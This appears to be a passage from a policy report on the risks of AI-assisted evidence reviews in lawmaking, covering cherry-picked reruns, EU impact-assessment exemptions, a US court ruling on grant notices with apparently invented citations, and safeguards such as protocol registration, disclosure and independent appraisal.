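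Scrutiny works less well if the opponents also select. Suppose, in the ten-review example, that the opposition runs ten reviews too and publishes the least favorable one. Both sides will find the review they want 89% of the time, whether or not the policy works. A legislator who then sees one review from each side learns nothing from them and is back at 50%, which is still better than a false 80%.

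A single review is more informative if a neutral committee runs it and publishes it whatever it concludes. A favourable result then raises the legislator's confidence from 53% to 82%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 22%. This calculation assumes the runs are independent, so the committee should use a different model from the ministry's if it can.

The other argument for cheap reviews is that policymakers would usually have no review otherwise. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covered 145 studies, mostly from health. According to Global Health Trials' summary, the two most common barriers were poor access to good, relevant research and research that did not arrive in time. AI addresses both directly. But the most common facilitators were collaboration and better relationships between researchers and policymakers,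 and a policy team that relies on an AI tool may have less of either.

### What decides between the two views

Both views can be right about different reviews. Cheap reviews help a commissioner who wants to know the answer, because running a review ten times shows how stable the answer is. They are even more useful to a commissioner who wants support for a position, because that commissioner can publish the most favorable review and hide the other nine unless something prevents it.

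The state of the research matters most at the start. If reviews of a well-studied question were wrong only 1% of the time, the most favourable of ten would still justify 91% confidence, because there would be few wrong reviews to pick. If they were wrong 5% of the time, it would justify 71%. Departments seldom commission reviews on questions this settled.

It also matters whether anyone outside the policy team can find out how many reviews it ran. Miao and colleagues could see every attempt because they set up the logging themselves. A civil servant using a personal chatbot account may leave no record that a committee could request. A duty to publish every review would apply only to recorded runs.

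People also need time and a reason to check a review. A committee that receives the review a week before the vote can rerun it, but only if it has the question, the inclusion rules and the name of the model. On technical matters such as tax reminders, where few people have strong views, a mayor may act on a brief that nobody challenges. On immigration, opponents will check, but the legislators who read their findings are the most likely to misread them. Incentives may help. Research to Action's *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (2019) describes a study in which Ethiopian officials made significantly fewer errors in their beliefs when they had an incentive to gather evidence before deciding.

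A committee that has the prompt can test for selection by running it ten times and counting how many answers match the published one. If only two match, that is weak evidence by itself, because a department that ran its review once would get such an answer 20% of the time. If the same thing happens with five reviews in a row from one department, chance is an unlikely explanation (0.2⁵ is about 0.03%). The committee has to run the test while the supplier still offers the model the department used.

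## Testing the evidence before and after it becomes law

One way to test a ministry's evidence review is to rerun it. Analysts, regulatory reviewers, budget officials and legislators can also question the evidence before a vote, and judges sometimes can afterwards. Each can refuse something different, but a government in a hurry can bypass any of them.

### Who can refuse what

| Who | What they can refuse to do | How a government gets round them |
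|---|---|---|
| Departmental analysts | Sign off figures or claims they do not believe | The policy team never shows them the review |
| Regulatory scrutineers | Approve a poor impact assessment | The minister goes ahead anyway, or nobody writes an assessment |
| Budget offices | Count a saving they find implausible | The vote takes place before the estimate appears |
| Legislative committees | Recommend a bill, or accept a summary without the documents behind it | The timetable is short, or the government has a loyal majority |
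| Courts | Uphold an official decision that lacks good reasons | The legislature puts the decision into a statute |

Weak evidence is harder to hide in an impact assessment than in a summary of research, because an assessment usually has to compare several options, including doing nothing, and estimate the effects of each. If Illinois officials had written one for the prison tours, they would have had to estimate how many offences the tours would prevent, and a legislator could have asked where the estimate came from. A fluent AI-assisted synthesis can support a bill without giving such an estimate.

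Britain set up the Regulatory Policy Committee to publish opinions on whether departments' impact assessments are fit for purpose. A bad opinion embarrasses the minister and gives opponents something to quote, but it does not stop the bill. The European Commission has a similar Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reads draft assessments before the Commission adopts a proposal. Unlike in Britain, officials normally need a positive opinion to proceed, although the commissioners can overrule the board. Both bodies work from the assessment that officials give them, so they may notice a missing option or an unexplained benefit but are unlikely to read every study it cites.

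Budget offices such as the US Congressional Budget Office ask a narrower question, which is what a bill would cost. The CBO can leave out savings it doesn't believe, so in the mentoring example it could reject the think tank's £300 million saving. But it would not assess whether mentoring keeps teenagers out of crime, so a useless programme with honestly estimated costs would pass its check.

### When nobody writes the impact assessment

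The European Commission's "Better Regulation" rules require an impact assessment if a proposal is likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects and there is more than one way to act. The rules allow exceptions for "political urgency" but do not define the term. Civil society groups challenged three uses of this exception in complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave.

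The complaints concerned a 2023 package against migrant smuggling, a 2024 proposal to loosen environmental conditions for farmers after widespread protests, and a 2025 proposal, part of the Omnibus I package, to reduce companies' sustainability duties. Nobody disputed that all three would normally have needed an impact assessment. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) concluded that the procedural failings, taken together, amounted to maladministration.

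The Commission had kept almost no record of its decisions to skip the assessments. For the omnibus proposal, it produced one email from a senior official that gave no reason, and for the other two it could show no written decision. It had publicly justified the omnibus exemption by the "critical urgency" of competitiveness, but it described simplification as a "priority" on its website and in the accompanying documents. The Ombudsman pointed out that urgency and priority are different things. Under the Commission's reading, its leaders could make any situation urgent by calling it urgent.

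When officials skip an assessment, they are supposed to publish an "analytical document" setting out the evidence within three months of the proposal. The Commission proposed the farming changes on 15 March 2024, and the law was in place by 13 May. The analytical document appeared seven months after that, so legislators voted without it. Even if the Commission had met its deadline, the document could have come out a month after the law.

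The Commission argued that its rules are internal guidance rather than binding law, that some of the farm protests had turned violent, and that it already had enough evidence. It also pointed out that the Parliament and the Council, which adopt EU laws, had passed the farming proposal within two months and almost unchanged. That suggests they agreed it was urgent, but it doesn't show that they knew its effects.

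The claim to have enough evidence is weaker still. For the omnibus proposal, the Commission relied partly on the impact assessments for the original laws, which had supported broad duties on companies. The complainants asked how those assessments could also justify cutting the duties back. If circumstances had changed that much, the Commission needed to find out how the change affected its earlier conclusions. In the farming case, it deliberately consulted only the four main farming organisations, and most of the studies it used were about paperwork, with little on the environment.

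The Ombudsman declined to judge the evidence itself, which she considered mainly a task for the Parliament and the Council. She also cannot annul a law or order the Commission to withdraw a proposal. The Parliament had settled its negotiating position on the omnibus proposal twelve days before her finding.

In February 2026 the Commission agreed to record and explain future exemptions, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026). In April the Commission listed four factors in judging urgency: shocks or crises, the consequences of not acting, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The first three would exclude some proposals from being treated as urgent, but a government can claim the fourth at almost any time. The Ombudsman found the reply constructive but short on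 concrete steps, closed the cases in June 2026, and plans to monitor the revised rules.

Officials can now get an AI-drafted review of published research within hours, which weakens the argument that there is no time for evidence. But a faster review would not have provided the missing consultation or reasons. The Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the omnibus proposal, although even its fast-track procedure allows 48. The old rules did not specify what an analytical document should contain, so a few pages of AI-generated text could have satisfied them. The Commission has now promised a list of minimum contents, including the problem, the measures and their main effects.

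### A statute that requires proof

When a law requires evidence, a weak review can become a legal problem. One of the clearest statutory evidence standards governs the US Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which Congress created in its spending act for 2010 after teenage birth rates began to rise. The standard's wording has barely changed since, and Congress gave the program $101 million for 2026.

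After a deduction for training, evaluation and support, 75% of the money must go to replicating programmes that have been "proven effective through rigorous evaluation" at reducing teenage pregnancy or its risk factors. The other 25% pays for developing and testing new approaches, which can qualify for the larger share if they prove effective. This answers the common objection that evidence standards shut out anything new. All the programmes must also be "medically accurate and age appropriate".

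Congress did not specify in the standard who decides whether a programme is proven. For most of the programme's history, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) identified eligible programmes through its own evidence review, a process similar to expert peer review. Because HHS had created the review, it could also stop using it.

On 23 June 2026, HHS invited applications under new conditions. Programmes had to include abstinence education and promote "body literacy", by which it meant understanding how a healthy body works. The notice for the proven-programme money did not mention the evidence review. Three days later, the department cancelled grants to 53 of the programme's 66 recipients, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. The grants were due to run until 2028.

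Two county governments, a Planned Parenthood organisation and SIECUS, a charity that promotes sex education, sued in July. Public Citizen (2026), one of the groups representing them, has published the brief. The brief quotes the notices' main claim for body literacy, that girls who learn it "are much more likely to remain abstinent compared to their body-illiterate peers". The notices cited journal articles to support this claim.

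### Seven references

On 4 July 2026, a legal assistant working for the plaintiffs tried to find all seven studies that the two notices cited. Democracy Forward's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) includes a declaration by Kate Talmor, one of the lawyers, that describes the search. The assistant pasted each reference into Google and found an exact match for only two. For the rest, she opened the contents pages of the journal issues and searched the supposed authors' publication lists.

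| Reference in the notices | What the assistant found |
|---|---|
| Hall and others on unintended pregnancy, *American Journal of Public Health*, 2012, pages 1–8 | Not in that issue, whose print articles begin at page 388 |
| Polis and Zabin, "Missed Conception", *Contraception*, 2012 | Not in that issue, but the pair had published a similar title in another journal |
| Manhart and others on adolescents with overlapping sexual partners, *American Journal of Public Health*, 2011 | Not in that issue, but Manhart had published a similar title, about people aged 18 to 39, in another journal |
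| Klaus on abstinence and fertility awareness, Life Issues Institute, 2004 | Not among the institute's articles, and nothing similar on the author's list |
| Sinai and others on fertility awareness methods, *Journal of Midwifery & Women's Health*, 2012 | Not in that issue |
| O'Donnell on the definition of health promotion, 2009 | Exact match |
| Hebert-Beirne and others on a pelvic health curriculum, 2017 | Exact match |

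Talmor concluded that two of the seven references appeared to be made up and three resembled real articles in other journals. This evidence comes from one side, but anyone with an internet connection can repeat the search.

Only two of the seven references were sound, so an HHS official who checked one at random would have had a 71% chance (5 ÷ 7) of finding a fault. Checking two would have raised the chance to 95%, and checking three would have made it certain. Published cases of fabricated citations justify checking every reference, which would have taken an official well under a day.

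Even the two sound references look too weak to support the claim. The first is a one-page item on how to define health promotion. The second, judging by its title, is a study that measured girls' knowledge, but the notices made a claim about behaviour.

### What the judge blocked

Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on 19 August, five weeks after the plaintiffs filed their complaint. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) is a preliminary ruling. It decides, based on who is likely to win, what happens while the case continues.

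The government first argued that a court could not review how it chose to spend the money. This argument had succeeded in an earlier case that the government cited, because Congress had given the Indian Health Service a lump sum without mentioning the programme that the service later ended, so a judge had nothing to compare the decision with. Cooper held that the pregnancy programme was different because Congress had written "clear benchmarks" into the law. A court could not pick which programmes to fund, but it could ask whether HHS had respected those benchmarks. The words "proven effective through rigorous evaluation" therefore helped to get the case heard.

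Cooper then had two ways to find against the department. One was to hold that the new conditions broke the statute. He thought that parts of them probably did, since HHS itself had described a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", and nobody can replicate a programme that has never run. But he left that question open and relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which US courts can set aside an agency's decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning unreasonable or not reasonably explained. He found several likely faults:

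- Terms such as "normalizing" sexual activity were so vague that applicants could not tell how to comply.
- The department had not dealt with evidence against abstinence-only teaching, or with the difficulty of preventing teenage pregnancy without discussing sex.
- It had not explained why every project testing new approaches had to focus on body literacy.
- It had changed course without acknowledging it. For example, it had cut the length of grants from five years to two, after previously arguing that shorter grants gave projects too little time.

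One sentence of the 61 pages covers the invented references, supported by a quotation from Talmor's declaration. Cooper wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that anyone had used AI, and the record did not establish how the references came about. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) reports that HHS did not answer a request for comment from The Washington Post.

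Even without that sentence, the policy would probably have failed. If the department had accurately cited seven weak studies, its notices would still have been vague, and it would still not have explained its change of course. Agencies therefore need more than accurate footnotes to defend a policy. Opponents, however, may not be able to defeat an otherwise well-reasoned policy by exposing a false footnote.

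At the hearing, the government's lawyer softened the conditions, saying that not all of the teaching had to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper refused to consider this, because a court reviews the reasons an agency gave when it made its decision, not reasons its lawyers offer later. The same rule prevents officials who are already in court from using a quick AI review to supply missing evidence in defense of the old decision.

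They can, however, make a new decision. Another judge had struck down an earlier version of the same policy in October 2025, and HHS issued the new notices eight months later.

### What the judge did not restore

Cooper barred HHS from applying the new policy, including through the two notices, while the case continues. He did not order it to restore the cancelled grants, so HealthDay's title overstates the ruling. In the United States, a separate court handles most claims for money under government contracts, and judges disagree about whether grants like these are contracts. Cooper was not sure enough that he had the power to order payments the government might never recover.

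This limit affected the evidence as well as the recipients. King County, one of the plaintiffs, had spent three years evaluating a programme for young men in the justice or child welfare systems when the policy, which had almost no evidence behind it, interrupted the study. County staff had expected the study to produce another proven programme that others could copy. The county told the court that its money would run out within two months and that most of the work would then be wasted.

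On 2 September the plaintiffs asked the court to hold the programme's funds, and the two sides argued over the request until at least 16 September, according to a litigation tracker run by Georgetown Law.

### How well a court judges evidence

The ruling shows that a court can insist on reasons, but it is less reassuring about a court's ability to review research. Cooper wrote that the federal effort "seems to be working" because teenage pregnancy had fallen sharply since 2010, and he treated the fall in births as a sign of its success. But K-12 Dive reports that births to teenagers fell from 61.8 per 1,000 in 1991 to 11.7 in 2025, so the decline began almost two decades before the programme. Like the 1979 documentary about prison visits, this reasoning has no comparison group. Some of the funded programmes have good evaluations behind them, as the standard intends, but the national trend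 can't show that they caused the fall.

The evidence against abstinence-only teaching came largely from a declaration by a staff member of SIECUS, which campaigns for the opposite approach. Cooper relied on the declaration, which cites published research, because the government had offered nothing in reply. He noted that the finding might not hold for every age group or community. A judge in this position compares what the two sides have filed, and nobody in the courtroom searches, as a systematic reviewer would, for studies that both sides left out.

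A court is therefore better at catching a missing explanation than at deciding what the research shows. It also can't act until someone sues. Three of the four plaintiffs here had lost grants, and they had lawyers who could check the footnotes within days. If a policy based on a weak review slightly harms millions of people, none of them may ever have enough reason to sue.

### Why statutes mostly escape this check

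The Administrative Procedure Act applies to agencies but not to Congress. An agency gets its powers from a legislature, so a judge can check its decision against the law that granted them. A judge can usually check a legislature's own laws only against the constitution, which seldom requires evidence. For most American economic and social laws, courts ask whether legislators could have had a rational reason, and legislators do not have to show that they had any studies. Courts look more closely at laws that restrict certain rights, such as free speech.

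The spending act for 2026 illustrates the difference. In the sentence after the one on the pregnancy programme, Congress set aside $35 million for projects that teach only abstinence. It also told them to teach "success sequencing", the idea that young people avoid poverty by completing their education, finding work and marrying, in that order. The SIECUS declaration called abstinence education ineffective and the success sequence debunked. Yet the lawsuit did not challenge this funding, and Cooper treated it as a legitimate choice by Congress. The lawsuit instead challenged HHS for imposing much the same preference on money that Congress had reserved for something else.

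If Congress had written body literacy into the act itself and printed the same seven references in a committee report, the plaintiffs would have lost their strongest argument. The Illinois legislators who required prison tours in 2003 were in a similar position, since a court would not normally have asked for their evidence.

What courts can overturn varies between countries. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, although they can quash regulations that ministers make under one. EU courts can annul EU laws, and the European Ombudsman notes that the Commission must be able to show that it considered all the relevant evidence. But no court routinely checks the research behind a bill, so the last reliable chance to find an invented study or a missing trial in a review that supports a statute is before the vote.

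Legislators can widen what courts are able to review through the wording of a statute. A judge has almost nothing to apply if a statute lets a minister fund "appropriate" programmes, but has a test if it reserves money for programmes with a stated kind of proof. The test works better if the statute also names the body that decides which programmes have passed. The American standard doesn't name one, and its protection also depends on annual spending acts, so a future Congress could drop the words by not repeating them.

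### Submissions and summaries written with AI

Legislators also receive evidence directly from anyone who responds to a committee's call for submissions. In 2023 a group of Australian academics apologised to a Senate inquiry into consulting firms for a submission that falsely linked some of the largest firms to scandals. One of the academics had used Google's chatbot Bard in preparing it, and the chatbot had produced the false allegations.

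The firms noticed because the claims were about them, and they complained. If the chatbot had instead invented a trial showing that mentoring halves reoffending, nobody would have had the same reason to object. Parliamentary privilege also generally protects evidence to an inquiry from defamation suits, so fear of being sued does little to make people check what they submit. Witnesses need this protection so they can criticise powerful organisations, but it leaves the checking to the committee.

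If an inquiry receives 200 submissions with 20 references each, and a clerk needs three minutes to confirm that a reference exists, checking them all takes 200 hours. Software can do most of this checking, but someone still has to read the sources behind any claim that the committee plans to repeat.

Committees can use AI to summarise submissions, which would save time but could hide where a claim came from. For example, a summary of the Australian submission could accurately state that "witnesses raised concerns about the firms' past conduct", and a reader of the committee's report could not tell that a chatbot had made up the conduct. Models can also make subtle errors when they combine many summaries, as Claude 2 did in the Behavioural Insights Team's trial. Newer models may do better, but a committee would need to test them on its own submissions.

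Summaries also encourage readers to count submissions for and against a proposal. Suppose 600 people write to an inquiry about a mentoring bill, and 100 of them oppose it. One campaigner then uses AI to write 400 more objections, each in different words. If a summary reported that opposition had risen from 17% to 50% of submissions, the percentages would be correct. Clerks used to recognise such campaigns by their identical letters, but AI removes that clue.

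A committee can avoid much of this by reporting the arguments people made and the evidence they gave, but not how many people made each argument. It can also require the summary to cite a submission and paragraph number for every sentence, so that a clerk can check the original before an allegation or a statistic goes into the committee's report.

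## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

A parliamentary committee or a court sees only the review that a department puts forward, so the department's own rules matter. Common proposals are to register a protocol, publish every review, disclose how the team used AI, name a person accountable for the text, have outsiders appraise the review, and make suppliers refund faulty work.

The evidence for these rules is uneven. Researchers have compared results before and after registration of medical trials began, and before and after the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an appraisal committee. A few experiments show how well people check AI output. Most of the other support is recommendations from experienced reviewers, based on their judgement.

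### Registering the protocol

A review team registers its protocol by posting a dated copy that outsiders can use to check whether the team changed its outcomes or inclusion rules after seeing the results.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been entered in a public register before publication. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so nearly half might have reported success if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results.

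The comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that a similar share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later drugs were not tested against tougher competitors. But regulators had been approving fewer new heart drugs since about 1998, and the later drugs may have been less promising. Eighteen of the 25 later trials also first received funding before 2000, so researchers probably registered most of them after designing them.

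Economics offers a better comparison, because registered and unregistered experiments appeared in the same years. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur and Cook) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021 for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. Registration alone made no meaningful difference. Registered trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking, although careful researchers may also be more likely to write complete plans.

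Registering only a title and a broad question probably achieves little. A useful protocol sets the databases, dates, inclusion rules and outcomes in advance. For an AI-assisted synthesis, it also sets the model and the prompts.

Many reviews depart from their protocols. *Establishing a Minimum Dataset for Prospective Registration of Systematic Reviews* cites a check of 47 Cochrane reviews, 43 of which made a major change, such as adding or dropping an outcome. *Evaluating characteristics of PROSPERO records as predictors of eventual publication* cites research on PROSPERO, the international register of health reviews, in which a third of reviews had changed their main outcome or never specified one. Some changes are innocent, such as dropping a planned outcome that none of the studies measured. Registration makes changes visible, but somebody still has to compare the registered protocol with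 the finished review and ask the reviewers to explain the differences.

Registering a review on PROSPERO is free, but *The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO* reported in 2012 that the register accepted only reviews with a health-related outcome. A review of whether prison visits reduce crime would probably not have qualified. Policy teams can use a general site such as the Open Science Framework, where researchers in any field can register protocols.

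Under the same rules, a team could register a review until it had finished extracting data. That was a reasonable deadline when extraction took months, but an AI tool can finish it in an afternoon. A team could run the review, see the answer, adjust the inclusion rules and register them, and the entry would still meet the deadline. To prevent this, the commissioner can register the protocol before anyone opens the tool and keep logs that show the date of the first run.

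### Publishing every review

A duty to publish is meant to stop a commissioner from running ten reviews and releasing only the favourable one. It works only if outsiders know which reviews exist. *Unpublished systematic reviews and financial support* explains that researchers could not assess unpublished reviews directly before the PROSPERO register opened in February 2011, because there was no international list of reviews under way. By June 2017 the register had more than 23,000 entries, and anyone could look for the ones that never led to a publication. A department can let outsiders trace its own reviews in the same way by listing each one on the day it commissions it.

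A publication rule is hard to enforce without a list of commissioned studies. British departments did not always follow their 12-week publication rule, and the government could not say how many studies it had commissioned.

AI makes it harder to say what counts as a review. An official who asks a chatbot the same question ten times in one afternoon may consider it one piece of work. If departments had to publish every attempt, officials might stop testing ideas that could embarrass a minister, or move to a personal account. A narrower rule would cause less of this. A department that cites a review in public would have to state how many times it ran the question and how many runs agreed, and keep the uncited runs for anyone entitled to ask for them. If officials count honestly, this would remove most of the advantage of running a question ten times and citing the most favourable answer.

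### Disclosing how the team used AI

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all produce or support systematic reviews, have agreed on what reviewers should disclose about their use of AI (Flemyng et al., 2025). Under their joint position, reviewers may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour of the review, and they remain responsible for the result.

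Reviewers should declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as which studies to include, how certain the evidence is or how to word the conclusion. Their report should give the tool's name, version and date of use, the steps it affected, the reasons for trusting it, its limitations, and any interest they have in it. Where practical, they should also publish the prompts and outputs.

The joint statement supports a longer set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Nine of the statement's 13 authors also helped write RAISE, so a commissioner should treat the two as one expert opinion.

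RAISE grades AI tools by task, from acceptable with a brief disclosure to not acceptable at all. For now, every tool based on a language model falls under "proceed with mitigations", so the team must check its output by hand or test the tool within the review (Flemyng, 2026). One reason to reject a tool is that only its developer has tested it. Nesta's own team ran the published test of how Policy Atlas sorts documents, so a department that followed RAISE strictly would look for an outside test or run its own. Reviewers have not yet agreed how accurate a tool has to be, so a team that runs its own test should decide beforehand what accuracy it will accept.

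In practice, disclosure has often been thin. Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues (2026), in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*, studied 188 systematic reviews with an AI statement, found in May 2025. Only two gave their prompts. Descriptions of how authors had checked the AI's output were very similar, which suggests that many used standard wording. In 92% of the reviews, authors said they had used AI or other software only for writing, so many had few prompts worth sharing. The study could not include teams that used AI without mentioning it. Still, an AI statement did not guarantee a careful review, since only 42% of these reviews cited a registered protocol and 16 of the 188 rated the certainty of the evidence.

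Disclosure rules may also miss the most embarrassing errors. The joint statement generally exempts AI that only improves spelling, grammar or structure. Under the CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency), disclosure should increase as AI affects the substance of the work and not just its language. But Deloitte's team introduced invented books while using AI to complete citations, and South African officials said they had used ChatGPT only for editing. Under the joint statement, reviewers should declare AI that extracts bibliographic data, which arguably covers Deloitte's case, but a team that regards completing citations as formatting may not mention it. Departments should therefore require disclosure whenever AI has been used on the references, the figures or the wording of the conclusions.

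Fourie and colleagues follow their own advice by disclosing that a language model helped them collect and synthesise sources, draft a table and edit the text. They do not name the model or give the prompts, so a reader could not repeat the work. This much disclosure is enough for a short policy brief, but a legislator who wanted to rerun a review would need those details.

Logs can show how a team used AI to reach an answer. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that records the rules, sources and versions behind each answer. On 600 test questions about mostly invented policies, one version of the system kept a complete record and cited only documents it had retrieved, but it reached the right decision 53.8% of the time. The model was small, and a stronger one would probably do better. Even then, an auditor would have to judge separately whether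 each answer is right.

Logging takes almost no effort if the department's own tool saves prompts and outputs automatically. Having staff copy prompts into a form takes time and lets them leave some out.

### Whether people catch the errors

The joint statement, RAISE and CRAFT all rely on people to check what AI produces. How well people do this depends partly on what the tool shows them.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to judge answers that AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. They made about 30% of the answers wrong but plausible. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the false answer was a 35% rise in breeding success. They randomly assigned participants to see the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an AI explanation of the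 answer.

People who saw the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, and more quickly. The AI explanations also saved time, but people who saw them trusted the answers more and caught fewer errors. Early signs suggested that this was worse for complicated answers, for which the full text may be safer.

The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so a model told to look for faults might have helped more. The articles were also written for the general public, and clinical trials are harder to check. But a tool that explains why its own summary is correct does much the same as the model in the experiment. Departments should buy tools that link each claim to the original passage, and checkers should read that passage.

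Making people click "approve" does not ensure that they check. For *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), Islam, Sami and colleagues built a review tool that cannot continue until the user approves the search, the choice of papers and the final report. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of the 63 participants rated their trust in AI summaries without further checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who expected to save more time tended to trust the summaries more. The study measured attitudes, not errors, and had no comparison group, so it does not show that approval steps cause complacency.

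Islam and colleagues also cite an experiment in which interfaces that forced people to think for themselves reduced reliance on AI, but users liked these interfaces less. A department that buys whichever tool its staff rate highest may therefore end up with weaker checking.

Checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves. Drug researchers interviewed for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) found that AI sped up parts of their work but left them with more to verify. One stopped using it to find papers after too many turned out not to exist. Another worried that AI might consistently make animal studies look more relevant to people than they are. Spotting such a slant takes someone who knows the field, because each sentence could still be defensible when compared with its source.

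Some teams may want a second AI to do the checking. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted, then asked a model to review the data. The model found 2 of the 61 errors. It caught one of ten wrong dates and one of four pieces of unrelated text, but none of the seven wrong study objectives or the 40 entries in swapped rows and columns. It also gave page numbers as the source of some of the false entries. Newer models may do much better, but a department should test one before relying on it.

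AI is safer as a second reader when it can only add to what people review. The joint statement gives a 13% risk that a single reviewer wrongly rejects a relevant abstract, and suggests using AI as a second screener. If the AI disagrees with the reviewer, a person rereads the abstract, so a bad suggestion wastes a minute. In the test with planted errors, by contrast, a wrong answer from the model would have ended the checking.

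A team can measure its own checkers, whether people or software, in the same way. Suppose a manager plants ten errors in a draft, and the checker finds eight of them along with 12 real ones. If real errors are about as hard to find as planted ones, the draft had about 15 real errors (12 ÷ 0.8), so about three remain. The manager then has to remove the two planted errors that the checker missed.

### A named person who answers for the text

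A draft can pass through several offices unchecked because each office assumes that another has checked it. South Africa's draft AI policy reached Cabinet this way. The CRAFT principles call for departments to make a specific person answerable for each decision that a language model contributed to, and the joint statement makes reviewers accountable for everything in their review.

Evidence that accountability improves checking is mixed and comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had professional pilots fly scenarios in which automated systems could mislead them. Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Wilkins, writing about accountability and automation, cites a 2000 study by three of the same researchers in which accountability did improve performance. Pilots, unlike officials, face immediate danger, so neither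 study settles whether requiring a signature would improve checking in a ministry.

The easiest way to evade the rule is to sign without reading. A department can also choose a signatory too junior to delay a minister's announcement, who then takes the blame when the review fails. The signatory should therefore have the authority to hold the review back. The signed statement should also be specific enough for an auditor to test. For example, if the signatory states that they opened every source behind the main findings, an auditor can ask them about one of those sources. The signatory will need time to read the sources.

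### Independent appraisal

The WHO has the best record of a safeguard that applies to whole documents. It publishes guidelines that governments use to set health policy, and in 2003 it approved rules that called for systematic reviews. For *The use of evidence in WHO recommendations*, Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim (2007) interviewed directors or their delegates between September 2003 and February 2004. The 16 departments that issued recommendations published them in about 180 reports a year and relied mostly on groups of experts to develop them. Only a few directors said they had used systematic reviews, and only one reported grading the quality of the evidence. One director said, "We should have conducted a literature search."

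The rules were only a few months old when the interviews took place, so the interviews alone do not show that the rules had failed. But *World Health Organization Guideline Development* (Sinclair, Isba and colleagues, 2013) appraised ten guidelines published between 2003 and 2008 and gave them an average score of only 30.7% for rigour. Written rules that nobody enforced seem to have achieved little.

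After public criticism in 2007, the WHO set up a Guidelines Review Committee of staff and outside experts. It assesses each guideline at the planning stage and again before publication, and can refuse approval. Sinclair and colleagues matched the ten older guidelines with ten that the committee had approved, from the same departments and on similar topics. The average score for rigour rose to 68.3%, and the score for editorial independence, which covers conflicts of interest, rose from 20.9% to 73.6%. Seven of the ten pairs improved substantially, while three improved little or got worse.

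The assessors knew which guidelines were newer, and standards may have been rising without the committee. But Sinclair and colleagues also appraised three recent documents that had not gone through the committee, and these scored about as badly as the old ones. If standards had been rising everywhere, those three should have scored better too. The comparison is not conclusive, because departments that avoid the committee may be the least careful ones, but it makes the committee a more likely cause of the improvement. The scores measure how well a guideline was prepared and reported, not whether its advice is right.

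The committee causes some delay. Porgo, Ferri and Norris (2018), in *Common issues raised during the quality assurance process of WHO guidelines*, found that between 2014 and 2017 it approved 23 of 88 final guidelines (26%) at first submission. It had approved 58 of the other 65 by January 2018. The typical delay was one month for guidelines that needed small changes and two months for those it had turned down, but one guideline was delayed by 13 months. All 65 had problems with their recommendations, and in most cases the committee could not see why a recommendation was strong or weak. Two of the three authors worked for the committee's secretariat, so they had reason to present it favourably, but they also reported how often it sent guidelines back.

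Some departments have avoided the committee by calling a guideline a "policy brief" or "meeting report" so that it would not need approval. One director complained of a "monstrous bureaucracy", and staff told Sinclair and colleagues that the committee nearly collapsed in 2010 and 2011 because of mismanagement. The WHO issued more than 290 guidelines in 2020 and 2021. *Going into the black box* describes continuing concerns about how transparent the process is.

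A government could not send every AI-assisted review to such a committee. The WHO's committee received about 43 new proposals and guidelines a year, while officials used Policy Atlas for more than 1,000 searches during its pilot. Officials would also have a strong reason to avoid the committee if they had to wait two months for approval of a review that took a day. But most bills take months to prepare, so a committee could appraise the few reviews that support legislation while officials draft the bill.

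The planning stage deserves as much attention as the final check. Porgo and colleagues point out that some faults in a guideline, such as a badly chosen expert group or an unmanaged conflict of interest, cannot be repaired once it is finished. Similarly, if a review's question assumes that the policy works, an appraiser who sees the review only at the end can object, but correcting the fault would require a new review.

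### Contracts that make suppliers repay

A repayment clause lets the commissioner recover some of the fee if the review contains specified faults, such as invented references or undisclosed use of AI. It is meant to stop suppliers from skipping checks that the commissioner cannot easily see.

Suppose a supplier could save £2,700 by skipping 27 hours of checking at £100 an hour, but would have to repay £20,000 if the department found an invented source. Skipping the checks costs more than it saves only if the supplier expects to be caught more than 13.5% of the time (2,700 ÷ 20,000). The repayment clause therefore gives little protection to a department that never opens the references. If the department confirms every reference on delivery, submitting an invented source becomes very risky for the supplier, although other faults remain harder to find.

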